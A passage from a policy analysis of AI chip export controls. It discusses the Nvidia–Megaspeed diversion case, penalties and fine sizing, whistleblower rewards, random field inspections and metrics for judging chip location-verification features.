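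Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators that his company had tried to inspect some of the shipments but came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", The Korea Times reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into the company, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

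Nvidia says it did not know of any diversion and that the government never sent a formal warning. But *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) notes that investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. House Republicans also say Huang could not tell them what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. This does not prove that Nvidia chose to stay ignorant. It blocked Megaspeed without being ordered to, and Huang says Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Routine location checks would at least have shown which chips never came online.

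The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters in its guidance not to "self-blind", meaning to cut off information they would normally receive. A company that does this is still liable, and BIS usually counts it against the company when setting the penalty. The guidance doesn't cover a designer that never builds a location check, because that designer hasn't cut anything off. But once a designer has built the check and receives location reports every day, ignoring them would probably count as self-blinding. Requiring designers to build the check would therefore also make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

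### Remedies and who pays for them

| Remedy | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Independent tests before certification | Designers, through fees to a common fund |
| Random checks in the field | BIS, or exporters through a small levy |
| Duty to report failures | The designer, mostly in staff time |
| Loss of certification | The designer in lost sales, and customers who have to wait |
| Fines | The company that broke the rule |
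| Rewards for reporting diversion | Violators, out of their fines |
| Rewards for finding flaws | The government or the designer |

Independent testing works badly if the designer chooses the tester. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that hired their own environmental auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher.

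The researchers then changed the audit system for half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers recheck a random sample of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, according to 3ie, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. BIS could copy the whole package, choosing the laboratory itself and paying it from fees that designers pay. The laboratory should buy its chips from an ordinary distributor, so that the designer cannot prepare them for the test.

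Field checks can be small if they are random. Suppose that 2% of a designer's exported chips are not where its records place them. A random sample of 150 chips would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of including at least one of them, and the total number of exported chips hardly affects this. If only 0.2% were misplaced, the same chance would require a sample of about 1,500. At an illustrative $10,000 a visit, checking 150 chips on separate visits would cost $1.5 million, which a designer exporting 2 million chips could cover with a levy of 75 cents per chip.

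The visits also need to be at very short notice, which Rehman points out is normal in nuclear inspections. Inspectors can look for signs of tampering as well. Ansari argues that an oversight feature doesn't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as defeating it leaves evidence, but this only works if someone visits to look for that evidence.

A duty to report failures costs companies little, but it has no effect until a company learns of a failure. TSMC did not tell US authorities that it had apparently made chips for Huawei until TechInsights, an outside research firm, examined a Huawei chip and alerted TSMC. According to Lawfare, millions of the chips had already gone to China by then.

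For many designers, losing certification would be the most expensive penalty in the table. In the earlier example, it would cost the designer $14 billion in profit a year. BIS might hesitate to revoke the certification of a company whose chips American allies depend on, and the designer would know it. BIS could more credibly threaten a one-month suspension, which would cost about $1.2 billion.

### How large a fine has to be

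Suppose weak compliance saves a designer $500 million, and regulators detect it one time in four. The designer would pay a quarter of the fine on average, so the fine must exceed $2 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.25) to deter weak compliance.

| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed | Share of $60bn in foreign sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.0bn | 8.3% |
| 25% | $2.0bn | 3.3% |
| 50% | $1.0bn | 1.7% |
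| 80% | $0.6bn | 1.0% |

These figures rise if the fine comes years after the saving. With a five-year delay, and a designer that discounts future money by 10% a year, the $2 billion becomes $3.2 billion.

The Chip Security Act limits civil fines to twice the value of the sale. If violations were proven for 10,000 chips sold at $30,000 each, the fine would be at most $600 million, far below $2 billion. The fine would cover only the chips in the case, even though the designer saves money on every chip with the weak feature. A fine based on all sales of the affected model would match the saving more closely.

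Volkswagen's $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties came to about $7,300 for each car. The company had already agreed to settlements worth $15.7 billion. Those sums would surely have deterred it if it had expected to pay them, so its managers probably thought nobody would find out. Raising the chance of detection may therefore work better than raising the fine.

A large fine also gives a company more reason to hide a violation. Suppose the fine is $2.4 billion and the chance of being caught is one in four, so the expected cost of hiding a violation is $600 million. BIS could charge $550 million to a designer that reports itself before anyone else does. That is more than the designer saved by cheating, so it would still lose money, but it would expect to lose less by reporting the violation than by hiding it. A designer that reports an honest mistake and fixes it should pay nothing.

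### Rewards for people who report

Insiders are often the first to know about cheating. In July 2012, Volkswagen engineers explained the cheating software to two senior colleagues, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. Anyone who knew about that meeting could have exposed the scheme almost two years before the road tests did.

Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a person whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. On a $2 billion fine, that would be $200 million to $600 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not retaliate. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), and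 it then went to the House.

IAPS's *Issue Brief* predicts that the scheme would pay for itself. The scheme is modelled on a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. If rewards raised the chance of detection from 25% to 50%, they would also halve the fine needed in the example.

The scheme should work better against large companies than against smugglers. A shell company in Malaysia may have nothing left to seize, and then the informant gets nothing. BIS could offer a fixed minimum reward for those cases. People who find a flaw in a feature need a separate bounty, because the flaw may not break any rule and so may never lead to a fine.

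### Signs that the feature is working

A regulator should first track the share of exported chips that report, counting chips that never enrolled in the total. By Nvidia's figures, Fleet Intelligence covers about 1% or less of the company's chips in approved countries. Many of the others may be too old or too weak to need a check, and the regulator should count those separately.

It also matters how long it takes to explain why a chip is silent. Huang told senators that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, so a chip can be silent at first for innocent reasons. BIS could set a deadline for a chip's first reply, such as 90 days after delivery, and send an inspector if the chip misses it. BIS should look at the slowest cases as well as the average time, because smuggled chips are likely to be among those whose silence is never explained.

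A feature's false alarm rate determines whether investigators can use its reports. Suppose smugglers have moved 2,000 of 2 million chips, and a feature flags all of them but also wrongly flags 5 in every thousand of the rest. Investigators would get about 12,000 alarms, and only one in six would be real. For some features, nobody knows the rate yet. Ansari found no published figure for methods that detect AI training from power use, so a regulator should measure their false alarm rate before relying on them.

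A designer can reduce false alarms by making the check less sensitive, which would also let more smugglers through. To detect this, BIS could move some of its own chips to another country without telling the designer and count how many the system flags.

BIS should also record who first discovers each case of diversion. C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. If researchers keep finding chips this way after location checks become compulsory, BIS should ask the designer what the location checks on those chips had shown.
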